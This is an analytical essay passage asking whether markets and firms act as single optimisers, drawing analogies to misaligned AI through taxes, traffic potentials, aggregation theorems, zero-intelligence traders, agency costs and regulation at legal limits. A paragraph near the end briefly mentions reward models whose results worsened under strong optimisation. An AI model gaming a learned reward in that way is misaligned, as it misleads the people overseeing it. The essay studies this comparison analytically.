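It has to know the damage to do either. With a tax of *t* pounds, the growers produce 15 − *t*/2 tonnes, and the remaining loss is (*t* − 6)²/4. A tax of £4 leaves a loss of only £1, while a tax of £12 leaves a loss of £9, the same as no tax. Any tax between zero and £12 is therefore better than none in this example. Real policies can fail in ways that the formula leaves out. For example, a tax on coffee is a proxy for a tax on damage. If growers could clean their waste water for £2 a tonne, a tax on coffee would give them no reason to do it, whereas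 a tax on the pollution would.

*Life cycle environmental emissions and health damages from the Canadian healthcare system* cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that including the cost of health damage in energy prices could cut deaths from outdoor air pollution by about a third.

Ronald Coase, another economist, argued that the people affected could solve the problem themselves if someone clearly owned the right to use the river and bargaining cost nothing. Cutting production from 15 to 12 tonnes costs the growers and buyers £9 and saves people downstream £18. If the growers own the right to pollute, people downstream could pay them between £9 and £18 to make the cut, and both sides would be better off. If people downstream own the right to a clean river, the growers would have to buy permission for each tonne, and they would again stop at 12.

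The result depends on people being able to pay. If those downstream have only £5 between them, they can't buy the reduction, even though they would have demanded £18 to give up a clean river if they had owned it. Bargaining also becomes harder as more people are involved, because each hopes that others will pay. It could work for one farm and one fishery, but not for 10,000 sources of air pollution whose victims live all over the country, or for carbon dioxide, many of whose victims aren't born yet.

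Defenders of markets reply that the alternative to an imperfect market is an imperfect government. Governments also pursue poor proxies, such as GDP per hour worked, the standard measure of productivity. Muller (2024), in *Productivity and the Environmental Accounts*, says that complying with the Clean Air Act cost more than $1 trillion between 2000 and 2020, and that the standard measure probably captures this cost but not the benefits, which are mostly fewer early deaths. GDP grew faster than pollution-adjusted output before the Act passed in 1970, and more slowly afterwards. A government that aimed only at GDP would have seen the Act as a burden just as its benefits began. Elected politicians also answer to present voters, so elections leave out future people, as markets do.

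Companies can influence regulators. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) warns that competition can push companies and regulators to neglect safety, and that lobbying can block rules. One of its examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, after Boeing had pressured inspectors and taken shortcuts to keep up with competitors.

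This is a strong argument against assuming that any regulation improves on the market, but a weak one for leaving prices alone where the damage is large and measurable. Muller and colleagues found that the US limit on sulphur dioxide was far too loose, which was a reason to tighten the limit rather than remove it. The case for intervention is much weaker where officials would have to judge which wants are real, because there is no agreed way to measure the error.

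### What "misspecified objective" adds to "market failure"

Economists usually call something a market failure when a market doesn't reach an efficient outcome. Pollution is an example, but Ben's small share of the medicine isn't, because the market that produced it was efficient. The term "misspecified objective" covers both cases, because in each the total that prices maximise differs from the total we care about. The difference comes from an omitted cost in the case of pollution and from the weights in Ben's case. The term is useful because a list of market failures can give the impression that nothing is wrong with an efficient market.

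The term "externality" is more useful than "misspecified objective" for finding a remedy. An economist who diagnoses an externality knows that a price is missing and can try to supply it, whereas someone who diagnoses a misspecified objective still has to work out what is wrong with it. "Misspecified objective" also describes monopoly poorly, because a monopoly stops the market from reaching its maximum.

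But thinking about objectives draws attention to how strongly a market optimises. Suppose a single company takes over all the coffee farms. It raises its profit by restricting output to 10 tonnes, where the extra revenue from another tonne, 40 − 2*q*, equals the extra cost, 10 + *q*. If coffee did no damage, the loss would be £25. With damage of £6 a tonne, the best quantity is 12, and the loss from producing 10 is only £4, compared with £9 under competition. Restoring competition would bring the market closer to its own maximum but leave society worse off.

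In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published "The General Theory of Second Best", which shows that removing one market distortion can do harm while another remains. The comparison with AI therefore restates a known result about markets, though it may help people who know one field understand the other.

The phrase is misleading if it suggests that the market will defend its objective, because nothing in the price system acts to restore the three tonnes that a £6 tax removes.

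## Whether a market has a single objective

The coffee growers and their customers maximise a total that leaves out the river, although none of them intends to. Drivers on a road network do something similar, and in a simple case we can write down exactly what they minimise.

### Drivers who minimise the wrong total

The example goes back to Pigou. Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The first always takes an hour. The travel time on the second, in hours, equals the fraction of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them use it and an hour if they all do. The second road is never slower than the first, so every driver takes it and the trip takes an hour. If the drivers split evenly, half would travel for 60 minutes and half for 30, an average of 45.

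Let *x* be the share of drivers on the second road. The average travel time, in hours, is

T = *x*² + (1 − *x*)

which is lowest at *x* = 1/2. The drivers' choices instead minimise

Φ = *x*²/2 + (1 − *x*)

which is lowest at *x* = 1. As *x* rises from 1/2 to 1, Φ falls from 0.625 to 0.5, while the average travel time rises from 0.75 to 1.

The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced functions like Φ, now called potential functions, in 1973. Φ differs from T because it ignores the delay that drivers cause each other. Suppose there are 100 drivers, 50 on each road, and one of them moves to the second road. Her journey falls by 29.4 minutes, from 60 to 30.6. The 50 drivers already there each lose 0.6 minutes, or 30 minutes in total. T therefore rises by 0.6 minutes, while Φ falls by the 29.4 minutes she saved. Every switch that helps the driver making it lowers Φ, so drivers stop switching only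 when none of them can gain by it.

A toll can correct the error. Suppose drivers on the second road pay a toll worth *x* hours of their time, which equals the delay each driver causes. Their travel time and toll together are then worth 2*x* hours. The potential becomes *x*² + (1 − *x*), the same as average travel time, so selfish drivers now split evenly between the roads. The drivers gain only if someone spends the toll money on them, because at the even split the second road takes 30 minutes and the toll is worth another 30.

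Rosenthal proved that a potential exists whenever people choose among shared facilities and how well each one serves a user depends only on how many people use it. Many other systems have no potential. Suppose a fashion leader and an imitator can each wear red or blue. The imitator wants to match the leader, who wants to wear a different colour from the imitator. Whatever they wear, one of them gains by changing, and after four such changes they are back where they started. A potential would have to fall with each change and still return to its first value, which is impossible. Circular preferences have no utility function for the same reason.

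### Order without ends

Hayek distinguished between an organisation and an order. People set up an organisation, such as an army or a firm, to serve particular ends. A market order has no ends of its own, and lets people with different ends use each other's knowledge and work. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, summarising his theory, points out that no person or committee sets market prices. On this view, asking how well a market achieves its objective is a mistake, because nobody has ranked the ends it should serve.

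But an order without ends can still minimise something. We can predict traffic by minimising the potential, even though none of the drivers cares about it. Hayek's distinction rules out an objective that the market represents or that its members share, but not an as-if objective.

James Buchanan, another economist, objected even to that. In *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, Norman Barry had written that market patterns look like the work of an all-knowing designer. Economists who say this usually mean that a designer who knew everyone's utility function and resources could reproduce the market's results by decree. Buchanan replied in *Readers' Forum, Comments on 'The Tradition of Spontaneous Order' by Norman Barry* (Buchanan, Gordon and Kirzner, 1982) that people have no fixed utility functions before they trade. We can describe their choices afterwards as if they had maximised a utility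 function, but that function comes into being as they choose. He concluded that even an all-knowing designer couldn't copy the market's result, because only the process of trading defines it.

If Buchanan is right, nobody can say in advance what a market maximises. His argument is persuasive for new products and for tastes that people acquire by trying things. It is much weaker for insulin or heating oil, where past purchases are a good guide to future ones. His claim that the designer's task is logically impossible also depends on the assumption that free choices can't be known beforehand, which many philosophers would dispute. Even if that assumption holds, a forecaster only needs to be roughly right about what people will choose.

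### What individual rationality leaves open

Even if everyone has a fixed utility function, which Buchanan denies, their combined choices may not fit a single utility function. The budget-weighted total in the last section required fixed budgets, but most people's incomes depend on the prices of what they sell.

Suppose Ann owns 18 loaves and Ben owns 18 bottles of medicine. Ann always wants to consume four loaves with each bottle, while Ben wants four bottles with each loaf. If a loaf costs £2 and a bottle £1, Ann has £36 to spend and wants 16 loaves and 4 bottles. Ben has £18 and wants 3 loaves and 12 bottles. Together they want 19 loaves and 16 bottles. If the prices are swapped, they want 16 loaves and 19 bottles.

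| Price of a loaf | Price of a bottle | Loaves wanted | Bottles wanted | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | £1 | 19 | 16 | £54 |
| £1 | £2 | 16 | 19 | £54 |

Suppose a single shopper made these choices. At the first prices, the shopper takes 19 loaves and 16 bottles, although 16 loaves and 19 bottles would cost only £51. At the second prices, the shopper takes 16 loaves and 19 bottles, although the other basket would now cost only £51. No utility function fits both choices if the shopper always wants a little more of something. Ann and Ben are each consistent, but their combined choices are not, because expensive bread makes Ann richer and she mostly wants bread.

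In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved how general this problem is. Their results concern excess demand, the amount of each good that people want minus the amount they already own. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that only three properties of an ordinary person's excess demand necessarily survive when we add people together:

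- It changes smoothly with prices, without jumps.
- Its total value is zero, since people can spend only what their possessions are worth.
- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu showed that for any function with these properties, we can invent a population of ordinary consumers whose total excess demand matches it at all prices above some small minimum. The assumption that everyone maximises utility therefore barely restricts how the whole economy can respond to prices.

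Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved that total demand can take almost any form even if everyone has the same preferences and nearly the same income. But Kirman also reports results by Werner Hildenbrand and Jean-Michel Grandmont in which a wide enough spread of incomes or tastes makes total demand well behaved. In one of Grandmont's examples, this holds even if people maximise nothing and only stay within their budgets. The theorems therefore don't establish that total demand is badly behaved in real economies. If it is well behaved, the reason must lie in who owns and wants what.

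Many economic models avoid the problem by treating all consumers as one "representative" person who maximises utility. Kirman objects that even if this person's choices match consumers' combined choices now, they may stop matching after a change in policy, and economists usually want forecasts for such changes. The representative's preferences can also be a bad guide to welfare. Michael Jerison constructed a case in which the representative prefers one situation to another, although every consumer represented prefers the second.

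*Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* (An, Chang and Kim, 2008) tests whether a single household's choices can reproduce the behaviour of a model economy of varied households. The single household matched the economy's employment, consumption and wages only if its preferences changed over time or its utility function was of a kind economists consider implausible. An objective that must change to fit the data can describe past behaviour but doesn't predict much.

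### Prices that never settle

A market could have a well-defined equilibrium and still not move towards it. In Ann and Ben's economy, demand equals supply when a loaf and a bottle cost the same. But if bread becomes slightly more expensive, Ann gets richer and together they want more bread than there is. If prices rise for whatever is scarce, bread becomes even more expensive, and the economy moves away from the equilibrium until Ben can afford almost nothing.

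In 1960, the economist Herbert Scarf published an example in which prices neither settle at an equilibrium nor move steadily away from it. Ann owns one unit of bread, Ben one of milk and Cleo one of tea. Ann wants equal amounts of bread and milk, Ben of milk and tea, and Cleo of tea and bread. The only equilibrium has all three prices equal.

Suppose bread and milk cost £1 and tea costs £2. Ann can afford half a unit each of bread and milk, Ben a third of a unit each of milk and tea, and Cleo two thirds of a unit each of tea and bread. Together they want 7/6 of the bread, 5/6 of the milk and all of the tea. So the price of bread rises and the price of milk falls, but the price of tea, the only one that is too high, stays the same. Tea gets cheaper only after bread costs more than milk, and by then bread is becoming the most expensive good. Milk later takes its place, and then tea does again.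 If each price changes in proportion to the good's excess demand, the prices circle the equilibrium forever.

This calculation assumes that people wait to trade until an imaginary auctioneer has found the equilibrium prices, and real markets rarely work that way. But Christopher Anderson, Charles Plott and colleagues had people trade in a laboratory version of Scarf's economy, and reported in 2004 that average prices circled in the predicted direction. An economy like Scarf's isn't an optimiser even in the broad sense, because it doesn't move towards a target from different starting points. The first welfare theorem still holds, because the equilibrium would be efficient if the economy reached it.

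### Groups whose members can veto a trade

Coherence arguments seem to give another reason to expect markets to have an objective. Traders compete for easy profits, so it is hard to make money from a market through a series of trades that ends where it began. If avoiding such exploitation implied having a utility function, financial markets would have one.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Why Subagents?* that a market doesn't have a single objective. He compares a market to a committee in which every member can veto a change. Such a committee can't be talked into a series of trades that leaves it back where it started but with less money, because some member would have to agree to end up worse off. But the committee may have no preference between two options, because each is better for a different member. It then keeps whichever it already has, so its choices depend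 on its history.

In a market, the relevant history is hidden in the distribution of wealth. In an example adapted from *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, by the AI researcher Nate Soares, Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. Alice's utility is *p*² × *m* and Bob's is *p* × *m*², where *p* and *m* are the numbers of peppers and mushrooms each owns. An outsider offers the market 60 peppers for 10 mushrooms.

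- If Alice owns nearly everything, say 120 peppers and 20 mushrooms, the trade raises her utility from 288,000 to 324,000, and the market accepts.
- If Bob owns nearly everything, say 30 peppers and 20 mushrooms, the trade lowers his utility from 12,000 to 9,000, and the market refuses.

In both cases the going price is three peppers for a mushroom, so an outsider who saw only prices couldn't tell which answer to expect.

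Soares replies that this is a problem only if we count total peppers and mushrooms, since the market could have preferences about who gets what. But Wentworth's objection still applies to a market that considers each trade separately. Suppose one offer takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, and the next gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have lost nothing, and she could have given him one of the peppers. Soares argues that sufficiently capable traders would find a way to make such deals.

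Wentworth came to agree. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains the argument using the example of two friends who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, someone will offer anchovy in exchange, and John will veto it. If they have anchovy, someone will offer pepperoni, and David will veto it. So they keep what they have, and their average utility is 1.5 for John and 2 for David. If they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and their averages rise to 2 and 2.5.

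The agreement also gives the pair a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom. If they were twice as likely to start with anchovy as with mushroom, David could toss a coin to decide whether to give up his veto, and they would still have anchovy as often as before. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that a group will keep finding such agreements until one utility function fits its choices.

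This is a good argument about two friends with the same information. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it may fail when members have different beliefs about which offers are coming, or when the value of an option changes over time. Contracts also cost money to write and enforce. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no bargaining procedure can generally ensure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. This is because the buyer and seller each have a reason to misstate what the deal is worth to them.

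Firms and investors sign contracts that combine their interests, for example by merging companies or insuring each other against losses, so real markets probably capture some of these gains. But these contracts include only the interests of people who can sign them. So even if traders turned a market into a single maximiser, its objective could omit future generations and many others whom the market harms.

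### Traders who bid at random

Laboratory markets avoid Buchanan's objection because the experimenter decides what each item is worth to each participant. The experimenter therefore knows the highest possible total gain before anyone trades, and can measure how much of it the traders achieve.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random offers. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that students in his course on program trading wanted their programs to compete against one of his, so he and Gode wrote one with a single line of code. Sellers asked for a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers bid a random amount between zero and what the item was worth to them. The programs didn't remember, learn or try to increase their profits.

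In a market of six such buyers and six such sellers, the programs achieved about 99% of the possible gains, almost the same share as a market of students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a software error that could explain the result.

Part of the explanation is that the highest bid wins. Suppose one item is worth £100 to one buyer and £50 to another, and each bids a random amount up to that value. The second buyer wins a quarter of the time, and each time she wins, £50 is wasted, so the average loss is £12.50. If the item is worth £90 to her, the average loss is only £4.50, because she wins 45% of the time but wastes just £10 when she does. The average loss is also £4.50 if the item is worth £10 to her, because she would waste £90 but wins only 5% of the time. Buyers who would waste a lot rarely win, even though nobody is trying to prevent waste. Sunder reports that in a simple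 model with many such rivals, expected efficiency never falls below 75%, or 81% if sellers also make offers.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute Gode and Sunder's description of the limit on bids as a budget constraint that the market imposes. A real buyer may have far more money than an item is worth to her, and the market has no information about that value. Her own judgement stops her from overpaying, so the programs with the limit had a basic form of rationality built in. Programs without it didn't reach efficient outcomes.

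Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices converged. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with human traders. A separate replication, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, found that the results depend crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules.

The criticism is right about the constraint, and Sunder himself now says that the traders need the judgement to avoid losses. But avoiding losses is much less demanding than maximising profit. Near-maximum gains in this kind of auction are therefore weak evidence that the traders are clever, and no evidence that the market searches for ways to increase total gains. The measure also doesn't show who gets the gains.

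### When the description predicts something

Bialek requires anyone who says a biological system maximises X to define X and make testable predictions from it. This is a good test for claims about markets too.

Road traffic comes close to having a single objective. Engineers can measure how each road slows down as it fills, calculate the potential, and forecast how drivers will respond to a toll. Some of the forecasts are surprising. In a network that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968, opening a free new road lowers the potential but lengthens everyone's journey. In many wholesale electricity markets, the objective is written down, because the operator uses a computer to search for the cheapest combination of bids that meets demand.

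A market for a single good can also count as having a single objective if people spend only a small part of their income on the good, because a change in its price then has little effect on how rich anyone is. The coffee calculation, which forecast the effect of a tax, deals with a market of this kind.

For a whole economy, saying that the market maximises Negishi's weighted sum of utilities mostly redescribes the market's outcome, because the weights come from the equilibrium. That description does rule out inefficient outcomes if the market reaches equilibrium, but a policy that changes people's incomes will also change the weights.

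Knowing the maximum may not be enough to predict how trade proceeds. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, note that a legal price ceiling above the equilibrium price affects laboratory markets, even though it leaves the equilibrium unchanged and so shouldn't affect the outcome, and that a model with random traders accounts for many of the differences. Knowing the trading rules is more useful for predicting the ceiling's effect than knowing the total the market is supposed to maximise.

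## Firms as profit maximisers and the comparison with misaligned AI

Unlike a market as a whole, a firm has managers who set its prices, usually with profit in mind. When a tax or a law undermines one way of making money, they can look for another. So if firms pursue profit consistently, they are more plausible examples than markets of optimisers that would work around attempts to correct them. The two main reasons economists give for expecting consistent profit-seeking are that competition removes firms that fall short and that owners reward managers for profit.

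### Selection by profit and loss

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, gave the best-known version of the selection argument. He accepted that managers might act from habit or at random, but argued that firms whose choices happen to maximise returns will grow, while others will lose money and survive only with outside help. He concluded that economists can treat firms as if they were maximising. He saw little point in asking managers how they make decisions, and compared it to asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. He thought the only real test was whether the model predicts what firms do.

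One of Friedman's examples shows that a model can predict well on one question and badly on another. He expected that treating cigarette makers as perfect competitors would roughly predict the effect of a new tax on prices. During the Second World War, however, costs rose while price controls held prices down. Perfect competitors would have cut production, but the cigarette makers increased it substantially. Friedman thinks they wanted to protect their brands and market shares. This counts against perfect competition but not against profit maximisation, because a strong brand brings in money later. But if any sacrifice can count as an investment in later profit, the claim that firms maximise profit predicts nothing until someone specifies the period over which they maximise it.

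Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had already made the more modest claim that a firm survives if it makes a profit, and that to do so it only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they choose at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveller planned a route. But this only predicts which travellers keep going, and gives no reason to think that any of them would search for petrol if the stations closed.

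Long survival is also weak evidence of skill. In an example Alchian takes from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing, and one player in each will have been ahead the whole time. Similarly, we can't rule out luck as the reason a firm has been profitable for a hundred years unless we know how many firms started and what risks they took.

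The economist Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his doctoral thesis. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes the thesis as an attempt to identify when selection would favour maximisers. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that the answer depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned. For example, firms must keep the same methods long enough for selection to spread them. If a firm finds the best price one year and abandons it the next, its growth doesn't spread the good decision.

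*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews the models that followed. Profit maximisers take over in a model where prices are fixed, all firms have the same technology and each firm grows by reinvesting its earnings. But when prices respond to firms' growth, the ranking of firms by profitability can change, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner also found that a firm that maximises the expected value of its owners' dividends keeps only limited reserves, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Suppose its reserves cover two bad years and refill after any good one. If each year independently has a one-in-four chance of being bad, three bad years in a row will bankrupt the firm after 84 years on average. A firm that hoards its earnings will probably last longer, though its owners will be worse off. Selection for survival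 can therefore favour firms that don't maximise profit.

Selection may also be slow. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models in which competition takes a very long time to settle, and in which a weak strategy can hold out against a stronger one if enough firms adopt it early. It also reports evidence that large organisations can survive despite being weak competitors, because their size protects them.

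### Managers and owners

The owners of a large company rarely run it. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) analyses what happens when owners delegate decisions to managers who have interests of their own. The resulting "agency costs" are what the owners spend on supervising the managers, what the managers spend on guaranteeing their own good behaviour, and what the owners still lose when the managers' decisions aren't the best ones for the owners.

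Suppose Carla owns a firm and can spend its money on a grand office. Spending *x* thousand pounds gives her enjoyment worth 10√*x* thousand pounds. As sole owner she spends £25,000, the point at which another pound of spending brings a pound of enjoyment. If she sells half the shares and continues as manager, she bears only half the cost, so she spends £100,000. The extra £75,000 brings her only £50,000 of extra enjoyment, a waste of £25,000.

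Buyers who foresee this will pay £37,500 less for their half of the firm, so Carla bears the whole loss. She would gain from any audit or binding promise that prevented the extra spending and cost less than £25,000. Jensen and Meckling use this kind of reasoning to explain why managers hire independent auditors. It also explains why people buy shares even though, as Jensen and Meckling accept, managers do not literally maximise a firm's value. Preventing every departure from value maximisation would cost more than it saved.

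Owners can push managers towards profit with bonuses and shares, and the threat of a takeover may do the same. Several American states had passed laws that made it harder to take over companies incorporated there, and *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, compared these companies' plants with those of other companies. The protected companies paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. Their pursuit of profit seems to have depended partly on outsiders who could replace the managers, whereas a system that pursued profit for its own sake would have kept trying just as hard without that threat.

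### Targets and coalitions

Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize for his work on decisions in organisations, argued that people usually can't find the best option and don't try to. They look for one that meets a target, and adjust the target if it proves too easy or too hard to meet. He called this "satisficing". Jensen and Meckling replied that the term is misleading, because people who do this may still be maximising, once the cost of information is taken into account.

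A profit-maximising buyer and a satisficing buyer can behave identically. Suppose a firm is buying a part, sellers' prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between £100 and £200, and each new quote costs £2 of staff time. The best policy is to accept the first quote below £120. If the firm already has a quote of £120, another has a 20% chance of being lower and would then save £10 on average, so the expected saving is £2, which equals the cost of the quote. A satisficing buyer with a target of £120 would follow the same policy.

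The difference appears when circumstances change. If the cost of a quote rises to £8, a maximiser immediately switches to the new best cut-off of £140. Simon's buyer changes the target only after finding that the search has become too much trouble. The maximiser also needs to know the range of prices in advance, and learning it costs money too.

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March describe the firm as a coalition. The sales department wants plenty of stock, production wants steady output, and finance wants less money tied up in stock. On this account, a firm rarely merges these aims into one ranking. It deals with them one at a time, as each becomes pressing, and keeps some spare resources that make conflicts easier to settle. It may therefore reverse a decision a month later because a different department has a problem.

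### Whether a firm is an agent

If a firm is a coalition, it may be a mistake to say that it has any objective. Jensen and Meckling describe the firm as a legal fiction that connects many contracts between people, and its behaviour, like a market's, as the outcome of a complex process. They think asking for a firm's objective function is as misleading as treating the wheat market as a person with motives.

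The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the opposite view in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as a system that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on its representations to advance those goals. A group can meet this standard if it has a procedure that keeps its judgements consistent. Keeping them consistent is harder than it sounds. Suppose a board agrees to build a factory only if it would be both profitable and legal.

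| Director | Profitable? | Legal? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eli | Yes | No | No |
| Fay | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict the policy. The board can restore consistency by voting only on the first two questions and accepting the answer they imply for the third, but then it builds a factory that two of the three directors oppose. List and Pettit proved that, for connected questions like these, no procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike gives complete and consistent answers for every combination of reasonable opinions.

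They conclude that a group agent's attitudes are not just a summary of its members' attitudes. This is a good answer to the claim that a firm is only a set of contracts, since firms have boards, budgets and audits that detect and repair contradictions, while the wheat market has none of these. But it doesn't establish what a firm's goals are. The board above treats legality as a separate condition, and a university could be a group agent without seeking profit.

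### How much profit firms give up

Cyert and March tested their account on a department store. Its buyers set ordinary prices by dividing an item's cost by 0.6 and rounding to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $6 sold for $9.95. This rule predicted 188 of 197 prices to the cent, without any estimate of demand.

The success of the rule doesn't prove that the store was failing to maximise. If elasticity, the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1%, is a constant *e*, the most profitable price is

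cost × *e*/(*e* − 1)

If the elasticity of demand is 2.5, the profit-maximising price is cost divided by 0.6, which is the same price the store's rule gives. To tell whether the store is maximising profit or following a habit, we need to know whether its prices change when elasticity does.

In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow used sales records from 73 chains of food stores, drugstores and general retailers. They estimated how sensitive demand was to price at each store and found large differences within chains, but most chains charged nearly the same price everywhere. The median chain gave up an estimated $16 million of profit a year by doing so. Differences in average prices between chains were much closer to what profit maximisation would predict. People in the industry often explained uniform prices by inertia or by concern for the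 chain's image. If customers would resent different prices, the chains lost less profit than estimated.

A small calculation shows why such a policy can last. Suppose an item costs the chain £1, its price elasticity of demand is 2 in one store and 3 in another, and each store would earn £100 at its own best price, which is £2 in the first and £1.50 in the second. At the best single price, about £1.67, the two stores together still earn £193 instead of £200. Moderate pricing errors near the maximum reduce profit only slightly, so owners and competitors have little reason to notice them, and even less if rival chains make the same mistake.

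Firms also make larger mistakes, such as managing badly. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007) interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored each firm on 18 practices, such as how it tracks performance and rewards staff. The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firms were doing. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Bad management was more common where competition was weak and in family firms that had passed control to the eldest son.

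Those results are correlations, but Bloom and other colleagues later ran an experiment with 17 Indian textile firms. Randomly chosen plants received five months of free consulting, while the comparison plants received only a one-month assessment. The advice covered basics such as recording defects and tracking stock, and it raised productivity by 17% in the first year. The researchers estimated the gain at more than $300,000 a plant, so the firms had been missing a large profit. This was apparently because many owners didn't know about the practices or doubted they would help. Eight or nine years later, the plants had dropped about half the practices they had adopted.

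Together, the tests support treating profit as a guide to the general direction of a firm's decisions, especially under strong competition, but not the stronger claim that firms maximise profit exactly.

### At the edge of the law

Even an approximate maximiser may press against legal limits. LaCroix and Bengio argue that this follows from the mathematics of constrained optimisation, and the simplest case is linear.

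Suppose a factory makes two kinds of paint. Gloss earns £300 a tonne and gives off 2 kg of fumes, while matt earns £200 a tonne and gives off 1 kg. The factory can make 100 tonnes a week in total, and the law allows 150 kg of fumes. With *g* tonnes of gloss and *m* of matt, the firm wants the highest value of

300*g* + 200*m*, with *g* + *m* ≤ 100 and 2*g* + *m* ≤ 150

If the firm hasn't reached either limit, it can earn more by making more paint. Once it reaches one, it can move along that limit in whichever direction raises profit, until it meets another. So at least one of the best plans must lie at a corner.

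| Plan | Weekly profit | Fumes |
|---|---|---|
| 75 tonnes of gloss | £22,500 | 150 kg |
| 50 tonnes of each | £25,000 | 150 kg |
| 100 tonnes of matt | £20,000 | 100 kg |

The most profitable plan uses the whole legal allowance. Without the law, the factory would make only gloss, earn £30,000 and emit 200 kg, so the firm would pay up to £5,000 a week to have the limit abolished. LaCroix and Bengio regard corporate lobbying as strong evidence that real firms are in this position. They also point out that when a firm operates right at the legal limit, a small accident or a slightly mistaken law can cause harm.

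They concede that non-convex problems, such as those where profit has several separate peaks, can have solutions away from the edge. But even a single peak may lie well inside the limit if each extra tonne earns less than the one before. Most laws also forbid things that would lose a firm money anyway, so a bakery, for example, doesn't approach the legal limit on arsenic in bread.

Lobbying is also weaker evidence than they suggest. Suppose a plant can run a clean process, which is most profitable when it emits 50 kg of fumes, or a dirty one, which earns more but emits at least 200 kg. Under a limit of 150 kg, the firm chooses the clean process and emits 50 kg, well below the limit. The firm would still pay to have the limit removed, because it could then switch to the dirty process and earn more.

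A firm can also break the law and pay the fine. Suppose the paint factory's fumes vary randomly by up to 10 kg either side of its plan, and inspectors always impose a fixed fine for exceeding 150 kg. If the fine is £10,000, the firm makes the most money by planning for 140 kg, which earns it £24,000. If the fine is £5,000, it makes the most by ignoring the limit and producing only gloss, which leaves it £25,000 after the fine. A maximiser may therefore plan to stay below the legal limit or to exceed it, depending on the size of the fine and the chance of going over by accident.

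### Principles in place of rules

LaCroix and Bengio propose to constrain firms with general principles that people interpret, because explicit rules leave gaps. They draw the idea from deep learning. Early AI programs followed rules that experts wrote, and they did badly at tasks such as recognising objects or translating text. Neural networks learned these tasks from examples. Many such networks are equivalent to a set of simple rules whose number can grow exponentially with the number of layers. LaCroix and Bengio think that moral judgement is similar. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a business deal can combine in more than a million ways, too many for any legislator to consider, but a judge can still recognise a particular deal as dishonest.

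Under Canadian accounting standards, firms record the substance of a transaction and have room for judgement, while American standards rely more on detailed rules. A Canadian law of 2019 lists interests that directors may consider, including those of employees, consumers and the environment, but doesn't require directors to consider them. LaCroix and Bengio go further and suggest changing the purpose of companies from profit to the common good, with auditors who assess a firm's effects on society and a tax system that rewards or punishes the firm accordingly.

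Deep learning gives less support to this proposal than LaCroix and Bengio claim. It shows that learned judgements can represent a complicated standard better than a short list of rules can. But a standard for firms must also withstand people trying to exploit it. In the experiments with reward models, strong optimisation against a learned judgement eventually made the results worse. A firm that answers to auditors' judgement has a reason to influence the auditors. LaCroix and Bengio accept that explicit rules make officials more consistent and less open to corruption.

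The paint factory suggests a better argument for principles. It stayed 10 kg inside the limit because it couldn't be sure of complying and the fine was high. A principle creates similar uncertainty about where the limit is, so a firm that faces a serious penalty has a reason to stay well within it. But firms may also avoid harmless or useful activities that seem too close to the limit.

### Corporations as existing superintelligences

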